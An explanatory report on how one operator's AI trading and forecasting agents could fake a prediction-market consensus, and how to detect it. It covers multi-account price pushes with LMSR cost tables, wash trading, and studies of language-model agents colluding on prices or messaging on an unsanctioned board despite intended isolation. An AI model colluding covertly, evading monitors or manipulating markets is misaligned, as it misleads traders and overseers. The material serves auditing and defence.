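# AI trading and forecasting agents run by one operator: how they can fake a market consensus, and how to check

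## Market consensus, and what it means for one operator to fake it

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as who wins an election or whether a central bank cuts rates. Kalshi and Polymarket are two of the leading ones. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates Kalshi, and Polymarket's trades settle on a public blockchain. Forecasting tournaments do a similar job without trading. Entrants submit probabilities, which are graded with a scoring rule once the answer is known, and the organiser publishes some average of the entries.

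Trading on prediction markets has grown quickly. Reuters' *Prediction markets see surge in suspicious trades as popularity explodes* (2026) reported that Kalshi's annualised trading volume was $178 billion in May 2026, and that Polymarket's volume in April was about $10.3 billion, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. Combined trading on the two doubled between May and July, mostly because of sports, according to Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026).

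People quote the resulting figures as what "the market" or "the forecasters" think. The consensus is the published figure together with the breadth of support it appears to have. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that forecasts or trades without a human approving each step. One person can run dozens of agents, so far fewer people may be behind the figure than a reader would suppose.

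### The contract and its price

The basic contract is a yes/no question. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't; a No share does the reverse. If Yes trades at 62 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain 8 cents on each share she buys, because a share is worth 70 cents to her on average. A trader who thinks it is 55% likely would rather sell Yes, or buy No at 38 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the money on the two sides balances, which is why a price of 62 cents is read as a 62% chance.

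A market price only approximates what traders collectively believe. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that prices are close to traders' mean belief when traders are well informed, risk-averse and limited in what they can stake. Real markets depart from this result even when nobody interferes. Buyers of Kalshi contracts priced at ten cents or less have lost over 60% of their stake on average, so a price of five cents probably overstates the event's chance. An odd price by itself is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

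### Order books, automated market makers and averages

Kalshi and Polymarket both use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose the cheapest offers to sell Yes are 500 shares at 61 cents and 800 at 63. A buyer who wants 600 shares takes all 500 at 61 and 100 at 63, so the cheapest remaining offer is 63 cents. The venue publishes the last traded price, or the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell.

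An order book needs someone on the other side of every trade. An automated market maker removes that need: a formula quotes a price at all times and the venue stands behind it. The standard formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Let qᵢ be the number of shares of outcome i that traders hold, and let b be a number that the venue fixes in advance. The cost function is

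C(q) = b · ln( e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b) )

A trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i at any moment is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / ( e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b) )

and these prices always add up to 1. A larger b makes the price harder to move, and it also raises the most the venue can lose, which is b · ln n for n outcomes. With b = 100 and two outcomes, an untouched market starts at 50 cents and the venue risks at most $69.31. Somebody who buys 50 Yes shares pays $28.09 and leaves the price at about 62 cents.

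If ten accounts split that purchase, buying five shares each, the total cost and final price are the same, because the formula depends only on how many shares are outstanding. Nearly the same is true of an order book, where the size of the orders moves the price and the number of people placing them doesn't. So extra accounts generally don't give an operator more influence over a market price. The exception is a venue that caps each trader's position, as PredictIt did at $3,500 per market in 2025, because an operator can get around the cap by using several accounts.

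Tournaments that publish a simple average of forecasts are exposed to fake participants in a way that Polymarket's price is not. If 100 forecasters average 40%, one newcomer at 80% raises the average to only 40.4%. By submitting 80% from 25 accounts, the same newcomer raises it to 48%, at no cost beyond opening the accounts.

### Why independent errors make a crowd accurate

Average forecasts are worth publishing because individual errors cancel. Suppose each forecaster's error is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, the error of the average of n forecasts has standard deviation σ/√n. For example, if 100 independent forecasters are each typically off by 20 points, their average is typically off by 2 points.

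Errors stop cancelling out when forecasters are wrong in the same direction. If the errors of every pair of those forecasters have a correlation of 0.25, the typical miss of the average levels off at about 10 points, however many more join. The hundred then carry about as much information as four independent forecasters, which is their effective number. At the extreme, 25 copies of one agent add one opinion, counted 25 times. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that every forecaster shares.

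According to Smart and colleagues, the "wisdom of crowds" assumes that participants are independent and diverse and that none of them dominates, but real markets do not always meet these assumptions. The last one looks especially doubtful. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers more than 3.1 million Polymarket wallets, attributes 79.2% of the money in play to the top 1% of them.

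A market price can be accurate despite this, because it doesn't depend on how many people trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of Kalshi's election markets, found that users with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of all users and 78.7% of dollar volume. They earned 1.5% on what they traded, while users who traded once lost 55.9%. Research reported by The Jerusalem Post also found that prices are closer to the eventual result when skilled traders account for more of the activity. But if a few hundred accounts largely determine the price, it matters a great deal whether they belong to a few hundred people or to one operator.

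### What agents do in these markets today

*How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain-data vendor Bitquery, is the most complete dated count of automation on Polymarket. It covers 1.65 billion trades made between 1 September 2025 and 19 August 2026. Bitquery classed a wallet (a Polymarket account) as machine-run if, in some month, the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Roughly 0.5% of wallets met this test (12,685 of about 2.35 million), but they placed 63% of all trades and moved 28% of the money.

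Those figures come from a study that Bitquery wrote with AI tools and published itself, though it states its method and checked its volume total against an independent series. The test for automation is strict, so it misses any program that pauses or acts slowly. But if a wallet passed in one month, the study counts its whole record as automated; counting month by month gives 56.5% of trades and 23.9% of the money. The data don't show who owns a wallet or whether a language model runs it. The share also depends heavily on how soon a market settles. Machine-run wallets supplied 55% of the money in the last 15 minutes before settlement and 16% when more than a week remained, so the 16% figure is the relevant one for someone who relies on Polymarket's odds for an event months away.

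Most of this automated trading doesn't look like forecasting. The economist Joshua Della Vedova classed a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 trades in total. Using that definition, Silverman, Popper and Patino found in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* that the typical bot made 89 trades per active day, against 2.2 for everyone else. Della Vedova's results, summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, show that automated traders picked the right side 49.9% of the time and still earned $133 million. They got in early and at good prices, much like a dealer who offers to both buy and sell and earns the difference between the two prices. A wallet that trades this way supplies liquidity, but its trades reflect little judgement about the event.

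Language-model forecasting agents are also trading real money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, adding live Polymarket trading in February. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each agent received current prices and its own portfolio, could search the web and keep notes, and then placed orders or held off. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket they lost 1.1% on average. These results are for last winter's models, so they are weak evidence of how well current ones would do. But the experiment shows that an outside group can set up a small group of such agents on both venues and leave them trading for weeks.

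Kalshi has no public ledger, so outsiders can't repeat Bitquery's count there. The heavy users in its election markets may be programs, or people who watch the screen all day. In a tournament, an agent submits a probability for each question. Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 research in which pools of language models rivalled a human crowd's accuracy on tournament questions. An organiser therefore has a decent reason to admit agents and can't treat every automated entry as abuse.

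### Common control, collusion and likeness

An account is a single identity in the venue's records. An operator is the person or organisation that controls one or more agents and keeps their gains. Accounts are under common control when the same operator controls them. Accounts and operators don't match one to one. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several Polymarket wallets and that several people may share one.

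A Sybil attack is an attempt to gain influence by posing as many participants. Computer scientists first used the term for networks that give each identity influence. Such a system is vulnerable when new identities are easy to create and it treats them all alike, as a plain average of forecasts does. Common control is a broader term that also covers accounts run without any intent to deceive. A trader may keep separate accounts for separate strategies without trying to pass for a crowd. Prediction Arena's six agents also belonged to one project, on isolated accounts, and the project disclosed this.

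Polymarket's best-known case of one operator running several accounts involved a human trader. In October 2024, four accounts held about $30 million in bets on Donald Trump winning the US presidential election, and they behaved so similarly that at least one blockchain analyst suspected a single owner. Polymarket confirmed that one French trader, who went on to win about $85 million, controlled all four, and said it had found no evidence of attempted manipulation. Whatever his intentions were, anyone who took the accounts for four large independent backers counted three too many.

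Collusion, in which several parties agree to act together but each keeps their own gains, can produce the same pattern of trades as a single operator. An operator with twenty accounts doesn't care which of them loses, since all the money is his. But a colluder who takes a loss for the group will want compensation, and each member can profit by quietly breaking the agreement. Colluders therefore need a way to reach an agreement and keep to it, which a single operator doesn't need.

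Agents can also agree without any contact if they share a model, a prompt, a data feed or a decision rule ("shared logic"). *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) documents this effect in a system that ran 3,505 accounts for 21 days. Users funded the accounts and chose the settings, and the same language model, Qwen3-235B, made the decisions for all of them. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour, with a peak of 441 purchases in a minute. The accounts' portfolios also grew more alike over the three weeks.

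The agents were trading speculative crypto tokens, not making forecasts, and they could react to the same price moves, so the shared model can't be the whole explanation. How information is displayed to the agents may matter as much. In a successor system from the same laboratory, agents saw a list of the top three gainers and bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't on the list. A checker who compares only the underlying models would miss this kind of common cause.

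An auditor can't tell from a burst of identical trades alone which of these situations produced it. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants an accurate number, since 1,500 owners of near-identical agents can be wrong together, just as one owner can. It matters a great deal to a venue deciding how to respond, because closing the accounts of 1,500 unconnected customers for choosing the same product would be a serious mistake.

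### False prices, false breadth, false volume

A price is false when trading holds it away from what the available information supports. One rich account can cause this. In simulations by Smart and colleagues, a large trader with a mistaken valuation shifted the price in proportion to its share of the market's capital, and the shift lasted longer when other traders learned slowly or followed the price. The simulated shift was temporary, but checking identities would not have caught it because it came from a single trader.

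The natural way to test a price is to compare it with prices on other venues and with its own level after the buying stops. On 7 October 2024, Polymarket gave Trump a 53.3% chance of winning, while two competitors had Kamala Harris ahead at about 51%. The gap was a good reason to look closer, but it could not show that Polymarket was the one that was wrong. Trump's win doesn't settle the question either, because both sets of odds allowed for it.

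The apparent number of supporters can be false even when the price is sensible. If an operator spreads one position over fifty wallets, the price ends up about where a single wallet would have put it, but an observer sees fifty backers. Comparing prices across venues won't reveal this. The checker has to link accounts to owners and add up the money each owner has behind the position. Polymarket's data is useful for this because its order-book feed and completed trades are public, as *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) describes, but the addresses are pseudonyms.

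Volume needs to be checked separately from price because traders can inflate it by wash trading, which means trading with themselves. Someone who passes shares back and forth between two of their own wallets at the going price can make the market look busy without moving the price or changing their overall position. Fortune (2025) reported on a Columbia University study that flagged 14% of Polymarket's 1.26 million wallets for activity consistent with wash trading, mostly because they traded often with each other and seldom with anyone else. The study's estimate of the share of trading involved fell from around 60% in December 2024 to 5% the following May, then rose to about 20% in early October. One suspected motive is to collect cryptocurrency rewards, which is unrelated to the forecast.

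Trading volume can mislead even without wrongdoing. Polymarket's ledger mixes ordinary trades with the creation, destruction and conversion of shares, so adding up the flows can misstate how much people traded, as Tsang and Yang (2026) show in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*. They separate exchange-equivalent volume from net inflow and gross activity. An auditor should establish which of these a headline figure refers to before looking for wash trades in it. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* counts the wash trades that are easiest to identify, those with the same wallet on both sides, and treats the result as a lower bound. Trades between two wallets with the same owner are not counted until someone links the wallets.

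## How agents under one operator come to act together

Accounts can come to act together in five ways. A central program can issue their orders. Their agents can run on the same prompt, model or data feed, pass messages through the operator's servers, signal to each other in public orders, or learn to cooperate without communicating. Each way leaves evidence in a different place. Some also arise between agents with different owners, so coordination alone doesn't prove common control.

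### Orders from a central program

In the simplest arrangement, one program makes all the decisions. It follows a plan, such as buying 50,000 Yes shares below 65 cents, calculates how many remain to buy, and sends each order through one of the operator's accounts. An operator with twenty accounts then appears to the venue as twenty traders. Even if a language model drew up the plan, the trades from all twenty accounts reflect a single decision.

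Combining the accounts' trading records may reveal a shared plan. Each account's purchases can look haphazard while the total rises steadily to a round number and stops. Other possible signs are that the accounts rarely trade against each other, or that they all stop trading when a server fails. Wallet tracing looks for stronger evidence, which is money that comes from one source and returns to it. Coordinated accounts may show none of these signs. The operator's files are more conclusive because they contain the order log and the access keys for every account, but a venue normally sees them only if the operator hands them over or an authority demands them.

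### A shared prompt, model or data feed

Agents also act alike when an operator configures them alike. Suppose forty agents have the same instructions and the same news feed. When the feed reports that a candidate has withdrawn, all forty sell, although nobody sent an order and no agent contacted another. The operator had already shaped their response by writing the prompt and picking the feed. If the prompt also states a conclusion, such as that a candidate is a 70% favourite, the agents are hardly more independent than accounts that take orders from a central program.

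*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much similarity matters among agents that set prices. In each round, every agent chose a price for its product, and cheaper sellers attracted more customers. The agents could see their own results and their rivals' prices from up to 100 past rounds, but they couldn't send messages. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest one for 100 consecutive rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each condition had ten runs.

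Two copies of one open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, both told to value future profit, settled on a price 22% above the competitive level of $1.47. Replacing one copy with a 14-billion-parameter version from the same family barely changed the result (21%). But when the partner was a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error from a table of past payoffs, prices never converged and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. So an operator who varies model size but stays within one family may add little diversity. These agents were setting prices rather than forecasting, so the percentages don't apply to a prediction market.

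The prompt had an even larger effect. In a smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents settled on a price of $2.31. When a short instruction to avoid collusion was added to the prompt, they settled on $1.04, just above their cost of $1 per unit.

Agents that share logic react at the same time and make the same mistakes. Forty agents might all misread a resolution rule in the same way, for example. An auditor can detect this by measuring how correlated the agents' errors are, but the correlation won't identify the owner. In Barton and colleagues' study, the accounts that traded in step belonged to many different users. To distinguish one customer running many agents from many customers running one agent each, the auditor needs to know who wrote the prompts and who keeps the gains.

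### Messages through a shared back end

Agents that run on the same servers can often read and write the same database or memory store. If one agent finds a court filing, it can leave a note there for the rest. The market's records would then show one account trading and others following after a delay, but this also happens when strangers copy a well-informed trader. The agents' logs are better evidence of sharing, because they may show an agent acting on a fact it never looked up.

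An operator can put its wishes in its agents' prompts before trading opens, or bypass their judgement and send the orders itself. Neither method needs a side channel (a path for information that the market's rules don't allow), so a search that finds no hidden messages is poor evidence that the agents are independent.

Side channels matter when somebody has promised or required isolation. A tournament might accept five agents from one laboratory on condition that they forecast separately. If they share notes, the organiser is counting one investigation five times. Side channels also matter when agents coordinate against their operator's wishes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from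 one another. An operator can therefore sincerely say its agents are isolated and be wrong. Agents may also hide information in messages that look innocent, so an unremarkable log doesn't rule out coordination.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of letting sellers message each other. Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, which made $90 the competitive price. When a buyer's bid met or exceeded a seller's asking price, they traded at the average of the two. In some sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt didn't suggest using the messages to fix prices. The study ran ten sessions with messaging and ten without, plus further sessions that added a monitor, pressure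 to make a profit, or both.

| Condition for sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $612.82 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $450.60 |
| Messages, with a monitor | $86.24 | $364.69 |
| Messages, under pressure | $96.26 | $377.81 |
| Messages, with a monitor and under pressure | $96.16 | $449.89 |

Sellers who could message each other kept their asking prices above $90, and those prices drew closer together over the session. Sellers who couldn't stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds. The effect on the prices of completed trades is less certain, because the 95% intervals for the two averages overlap. Despite asking for more, the sellers who could message earned less on average, presumably because their high prices left metal unsold.

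A note in the prompt, supposedly written by the chief executive, threatened to decommission any seller that didn't maintain healthy margins. The note raised the average trade price by $5.74, about twice the $2.81 difference between sessions with and without messages. Every seller had the same note, so the increase is an effect of a shared prompt. Agrawal and colleagues point out that sellers under such pressure might each independently refuse to lower their prices. We can't tell from the prices alone whether the sellers coordinated.

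The monitor was a separate model that read the sellers' messages. If it gave their conduct its worst score for collusion, all sellers could then send at most five characters at a time. With no pressure from above, average prices fell below the competitive level. Under pressure, the monitor made almost no difference. Monitoring messages probably helps when agents coordinate through them, and helps much less when every agent already has the same instruction.

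### Signals in public orders

Anyone can read a public order book, so the size, timing or price of an order can carry information to other traders. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a seller who lowers its asking price by one cent while the market is at a standstill. The change hardly improves the offer, but other sellers can take it as a sign that the seller is willing to cooperate.

The venue already has the evidence in its own order data, but the signals are hard to tell from ordinary orders. Traders routinely improve an offer by one cent to get ahead of the queue, and a dealer's program may do it thousands of times a day. An auditor would have to show that particular accounts respond to the supposed signal more often than to similar orders from anyone else.

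Agents also find it easier to keep to a tacit arrangement when they can see rivals' prices. When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's past prices from one of two agents, the markup over the competitive price fell from 22% to 7%. With GPT-5-mini it fell proportionally less, from 57% to 42%. A public order book like Polymarket's therefore helps both outside auditors and would-be colluders. It matters much less to a single operator, who already knows what all its accounts are doing. Deliberate signalling between accounts is probably a sign that they have separate owners, or that their operator has really isolated the agents from each other.

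### Cooperation learned without messages

Trading programs can learn to hold back from competing even when they can't communicate and haven't been told to cooperate. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several speculators who know what an asset is worth trade against a market maker, investors who respond only to the price, and "noise traders", whose orders have nothing to do with the asset's value. When one speculator trades heavily, the price moves and the others can gain less. If the speculators formed a cartel, they would trade more cautiously and earn more.

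Each speculator in the simulation uses Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an estimated long-run payoff, Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s. After each trade it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ π + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here π is the profit just made, s′ is the new situation, α is the weight on new experience, and δ is the weight on future profit. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. Although the programs used only the previous period's prices and asset values, they ended up trading cautiously and earned more than competing speculators would.

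The programs came to act together through two mechanisms. When there was little noise trading and prices tracked the asset's value only loosely, they learned a price-trigger strategy. Each program traded cautiously while the price stayed near its expected level. If the price strayed far from that level, they all traded aggressively, and all their profits fell. This punishment made it unprofitable for any one program to abandon cautious trading while the others kept to it.

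When noise was high, the restraint came from a flaw in the learning process. Aggressive strategies have volatile payoffs. After a run of bad luck with one, a program stops using it and never collects the data that would correct its low estimate, whereas good luck averages out because the program keeps using the strategy. Over time, the programs drop aggressive strategies and are left with cautious ones. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". He reports collusive profits at low and high levels of noise, but not in between.

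Both mechanisms make prices less informative, because informed traders act on too little of what they know. In price-trigger collusion, traders respond to a large price deviation with a burst of aggressive trading as punishment, which deviation tests can look for. Learning bias involves no punishment, so such a test would miss it.

Dou and colleagues describe their simulations as a proof of concept. All the speculators ran the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier, though according to the paper this isn't strictly necessary. Dou and colleagues compare the arrangement to a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. Goldstein argues that such results should carry over well to real markets because the programs can't distinguish a laboratory from the field. But that doesn't show that the simulated market resembles a real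 one. The speculators also used Q-learning tables, so the results may not apply to agents built on language models, which have been trained on text about cartels.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper's abstract says there was no agreement or intent. His objection to the word is fair and may matter to a court, but it doesn't make the price any more informative.

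A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, uses programs that anticipate how current trades will affect the market later. After good news, these speculators buy together and push the price above the asset's value. They then sell together to investors who bought because the price was rising. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) calls these buyers "positive-feedback investors" and describes the strategy as coordinated manipulation of them. Trading records would show an overshoot after real news, followed by several accounts selling at once. Ordinary overreaction also produces an overshoot, so the joint selling is more useful to examine. If this happened in a prediction market, readers who checked the odds at the peak would see a higher probability than the speculators themselves believed.

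### Why large groups are easier for one operator

Agents with separate interests find it harder to cooperate as their number grows. Keppo and colleagues ran their pricing experiment with two to five copies of the same patient agent:

| Agents | Average rounds until prices converged | Average final price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195.1 | $1.80 |
| 3 | 208.3 | $2.00 |
| 4 | 542.1 | $1.63 |
| 5 | Never within 1,000 | $1.51 |

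The agents' written reasoning changed as well. Groups of three wrote about matching their competitors' prices, while groups of five wrote mostly about the risk of being undercut.

The five agents' prices were further above the competitive level than the study's comparison suggests. The study compares every group with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under its demand formula, five competing sellers would charge about $1.31, so $1.51 is still about 15% too high, even though the five agents never settled on a common price.

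The same formula shows why large groups tend to break up. With a unit cost of $1, the quantity that seller i sells is

Qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / ( 1 + Σⱼ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25) )

Suppose two sellers charge $1.92, the price that maximises their joint profit. By undercutting, one of them can raise its own profit by about 22%. With five sellers at their best joint price, about $2.10, the one that undercuts doubles its profit. In the standard model of a cartel, members keep to the high price only if they care enough about the future:

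δ ≥ (π_undercut − π_high) / (π_undercut − π_competitive)

The three profits are what a seller earns in a round when it undercuts, when it keeps to the high price, and when all sellers compete fully. The more a seller can gain by undercutting, the more patient each member must be for the cartel to hold.

An operator who owns all five sellers cares only about their total profit. The undercut takes so much business from the other four that this total falls by about 20%. With total profits in the inequality, the right-hand side is negative, so even an operator who cares only about today will keep to the plan. The same reasoning applies to trading accounts, so a venue shouldn't assume that one operator's fifty accounts are too many to coordinate because five independent agents failed to.

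An operator may still give each agent its own profit target and not intervene further, in which case the agents could well compete with each other. Two accounts that undercut each other may therefore have the same owner.

### Replacing accounts with bad reputations

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) shows one operator managing many identities without any bargaining between them. The paper simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A single deceptive principal ran three, six or nine of the seller accounts. All its cars were in poor condition, but it advertised them as better and varied the style of the advertisements so that they didn't look alike.

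Buyers rated sellers after each purchase, and a seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When one of the principal's accounts fell below 0.3, the principal replaced it with a new one, which started at 0.8. Buyers saw these scores but not the sellers' names.

When the principal ran three accounts, a quarter of all sellers, it took less than 5% of revenue. With nine accounts it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. In both cases its share of revenue was well below its share of sellers. The accounts still hurt honest traders, because buyers grew wary and made about six bids per round instead of ten.

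The principal kept replacing its accounts, but buyers could still have identified them by their reputations, which fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers stayed close to a perfect score. Ordinary buyers didn't use these scores systematically. Telling buyers to be sceptical reduced the principal's share of revenue by about 30% when it ran six accounts. A small model that Karten and colleagues trained for the task detected 92% of the deceptive sellers, up from 88% before training. But it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time, so some of that success may reflect a reluctance to buy from anyone.

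Each condition had only three runs, and the market had no order book. In a forecasting tournament, an operator could do the equivalent by entering many agents, dropping those with poor records and replacing them with new ones. The agents that remain would have good records, some of them by luck. An organiser who keeps the records of abandoned accounts can check whether new accounts repeatedly open soon after others fail.

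## How far a coordinated group can move a price, and what it costs

An operator's influence on a market price depends on how much money its accounts hold in total and on how other traders respond. On a venue that uses the LMSR, a short formula gives the money needed for any price move. Other traders' responses are harder to predict, and economists disagree about how reliably they correct a false price.

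### The cost of a push under the LMSR

Take a yes/no market in which traders hold y Yes shares and n No shares, and let p be the price of Yes. From the LMSR formulas given earlier, the price of No is 1 − p = e^((n − C)/b), where C is the cost function. Taking logarithms gives

C = n − b · ln(1 − p)

Somebody who buys only Yes shares leaves n unchanged, so moving the price from p₀ to p₁ costs

cost = b · ln( (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁) )

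The number of shares follows from the ratio of the two prices, p/(1 − p) = e^((y − n)/b):

shares = b · [ ln( p₁/(1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) ]

With b = 100, a push from 50 to 70 cents takes about 84.7 shares and costs $51.08, or roughly 60 cents a share.

The buyer doesn't expect to lose all of that, because the shares may pay out. If the true chance is still 50%, they are worth $42.36 on average and the expected loss is $8.72. In general, if p₀ is the true chance, subtracting p₀ × shares from the cost leaves

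expected loss = b · [ p₀ · ln(p₀/p₁) + (1 − p₀) · ln( (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁) ) ]

The part in square brackets is the relative entropy between the true probability and the false one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Small pushes turn out to be very cheap:

| Price pushed from 50 cents to | Yes shares bought | Money paid | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
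| 55 cents | 20.1 | $10.54 | $0.50 |
| 60 cents | 40.5 | $22.31 | $2.04 |
| 70 cents | 84.7 | $51.08 | $8.72 |
| 90 cents | 219.7 | $160.94 | $51.08 |

For modest pushes, the expected loss grows roughly with the square of how far the price is moved. A 20-point push is four times as large as a 5-point push, and its expected loss is about 17 times as large.

All of these amounts scale with b. With b = 10,000, pushing the price to 70 cents costs $5,108, with an expected loss of $872. The venue's maximum loss rises in proportion, to $6,931, which is why *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls b a designed subsidy.

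The table shows the cost of a single push. If other traders bring the price back to 50 cents, the operator has to pay another $51.08 to return it to 70, and expects to lose another $8.72. The traders who corrected the price paid $33.65 for 84.7 No shares that are worth $42.36 on average, so their expected gain equals the operator's expected loss of $8.72.

### What extra accounts add

Suppose ten accounts make the purchase in turn, taking the price from p₀ to p₁, then to p₂, and so on up to p₁₀. Their costs add up to

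b · ln( (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁) ) + b · ln( (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂) ) + … + b · ln( (1 − p₉)/(1 − p₁₀) ) = b · ln( (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁₀) )

because every intermediate term appears once on top and once underneath. If each account buys 8.47 shares, the first pays $4.33 and the last $5.85, and the total is still $51.08.

If the venue capped each account at $10, a buyer with one account could raise this price only to 54.8 cents, while ten accounts could raise it to 70 cents without any of them nearing the cap. PredictIt's actual limit in 2016 was $850 per contract. According to Smart and colleagues, Kalshi sets limits contract by contract, some in the millions of dollars, and Polymarket has no binding cap per trader. On Polymarket, then, using extra accounts only makes the trades appear to come from more people.

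The appearance of ten independent buyers may still affect the price indirectly. A trader who believes that ten people reached the same view separately has more reason to raise her own estimate, and less reason to sell, than if she knew that one person had placed all ten orders.

### Thin order books

The cost of moving a price in an order book changes from minute to minute. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that traders who supply liquidity there can revise or cancel their quotes when new information arrives.

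Suppose the best bid is 50 cents, and the cheapest offers are ten shares at 52 cents and 500 at 70. Buying the ten shares costs $5.20 and raises the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer from 51 to 60 cents. A new offer at 53 cents would lower it to 51.5 cents, so the move lasts only until another trader notices and cares enough to respond.

Even a heavily traded market can have few offers at a particular moment. Tsang and Yang estimated price impact in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market using Kyle's λ, which measures how far the price moves per unit of net buying. It fell from about 0.518 in the early months to 0.01 by October, so the same purchase moved the price about a fiftieth as far. But late that October, one bettor in this market suffered "huge slippage", meaning that the order filled at much worse prices than the one first quoted. Analysts at the data firm Kaiko said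 the market seemed to lack liquidity, as reported in The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets*. This can happen even when λ is low, because λ is an average and a single order can fill only against the offers available at the time.

To repeat such an estimate, an auditor needs to know whether the buyer or the seller initiated each trade. Inferring this from Polymarket's public order-book feed gives mostly noise, according to *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*. The blockchain settlement records are a better source.

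In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) used those records to estimate what it costs to move a price and have journalists quote it. They found 44,976 moves of at least five points that came with concentrated buying or selling in one direction. They divided the typical cost of a five-point move by the fraction of moves that news articles cited within seven days. For example, if a move cost $50,000 and journalists cited one in twenty, the estimate would be $1 million per cited move.

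The estimated outlay needed to gain press coverage was between $0.7 million and $1.0 million for obscure and prominent markets alike, because journalists rarely cite the markets that are cheap to move. Citations rose by about a third after a large move, but the same news could have caused both the trading and the articles, so spending that sum might not buy coverage. The estimate also counts money committed, not money lost. In the LMSR example above, the expected loss on a five-point push was about 5% of the outlay. If Polymarket is similar, an operator might lose much less than $1 million, although other traders could make the position more expensive to maintain.

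### The argument that manipulation corrects itself

Robin Hanson has long argued that manipulators make prediction markets more accurate. Whoever pushes a price away from what the evidence supports offers an expected profit to anyone who pushes it back, like the $8.72 in the example. That profit should attract people who are good at judging the event. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* compares manipulators to noise traders, whose orders also carry no information about the event. If almost anyone can trade, he expects a real-money market to become more accurate as the number of rich parties known to want to manipulate it grows.

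*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who has a target price and faces a penalty that grows with the square of the miss. Other traders are uncertain about the target. In this model, the average target has no effect on prices. If traders expect the manipulator to add five cents, they can treat a price of 65 cents as if it were 60. Only the unpredictable part of the manipulation remains, and it acts as noise. More uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it raises the returns to informed trading.

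Higher profits for informed traders improve price accuracy only when the extra profit attracts new traders or pays for more research. In the simplest version of economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model, on which Hanson and Oprea built, one informed trader hides among noise traders. Doubling the noise doubles the informed trader's expected profit but leaves the price exactly as accurate as before, because the informed trader also trades twice as heavily.

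Early laboratory results favoured Hanson's side. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, manipulators often failed to make prices less accurate because other traders bet against them. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked outsiders to forecast what assets were worth from prices alone. Some traders had a stake in those forecasts and tried to influence them through prices, but the forecasts were no less accurate. However, these were small markets in simple assets, and a laboratory can seldom run enough of them to detect a modest distortion.

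### Five-point pushes on Manifold

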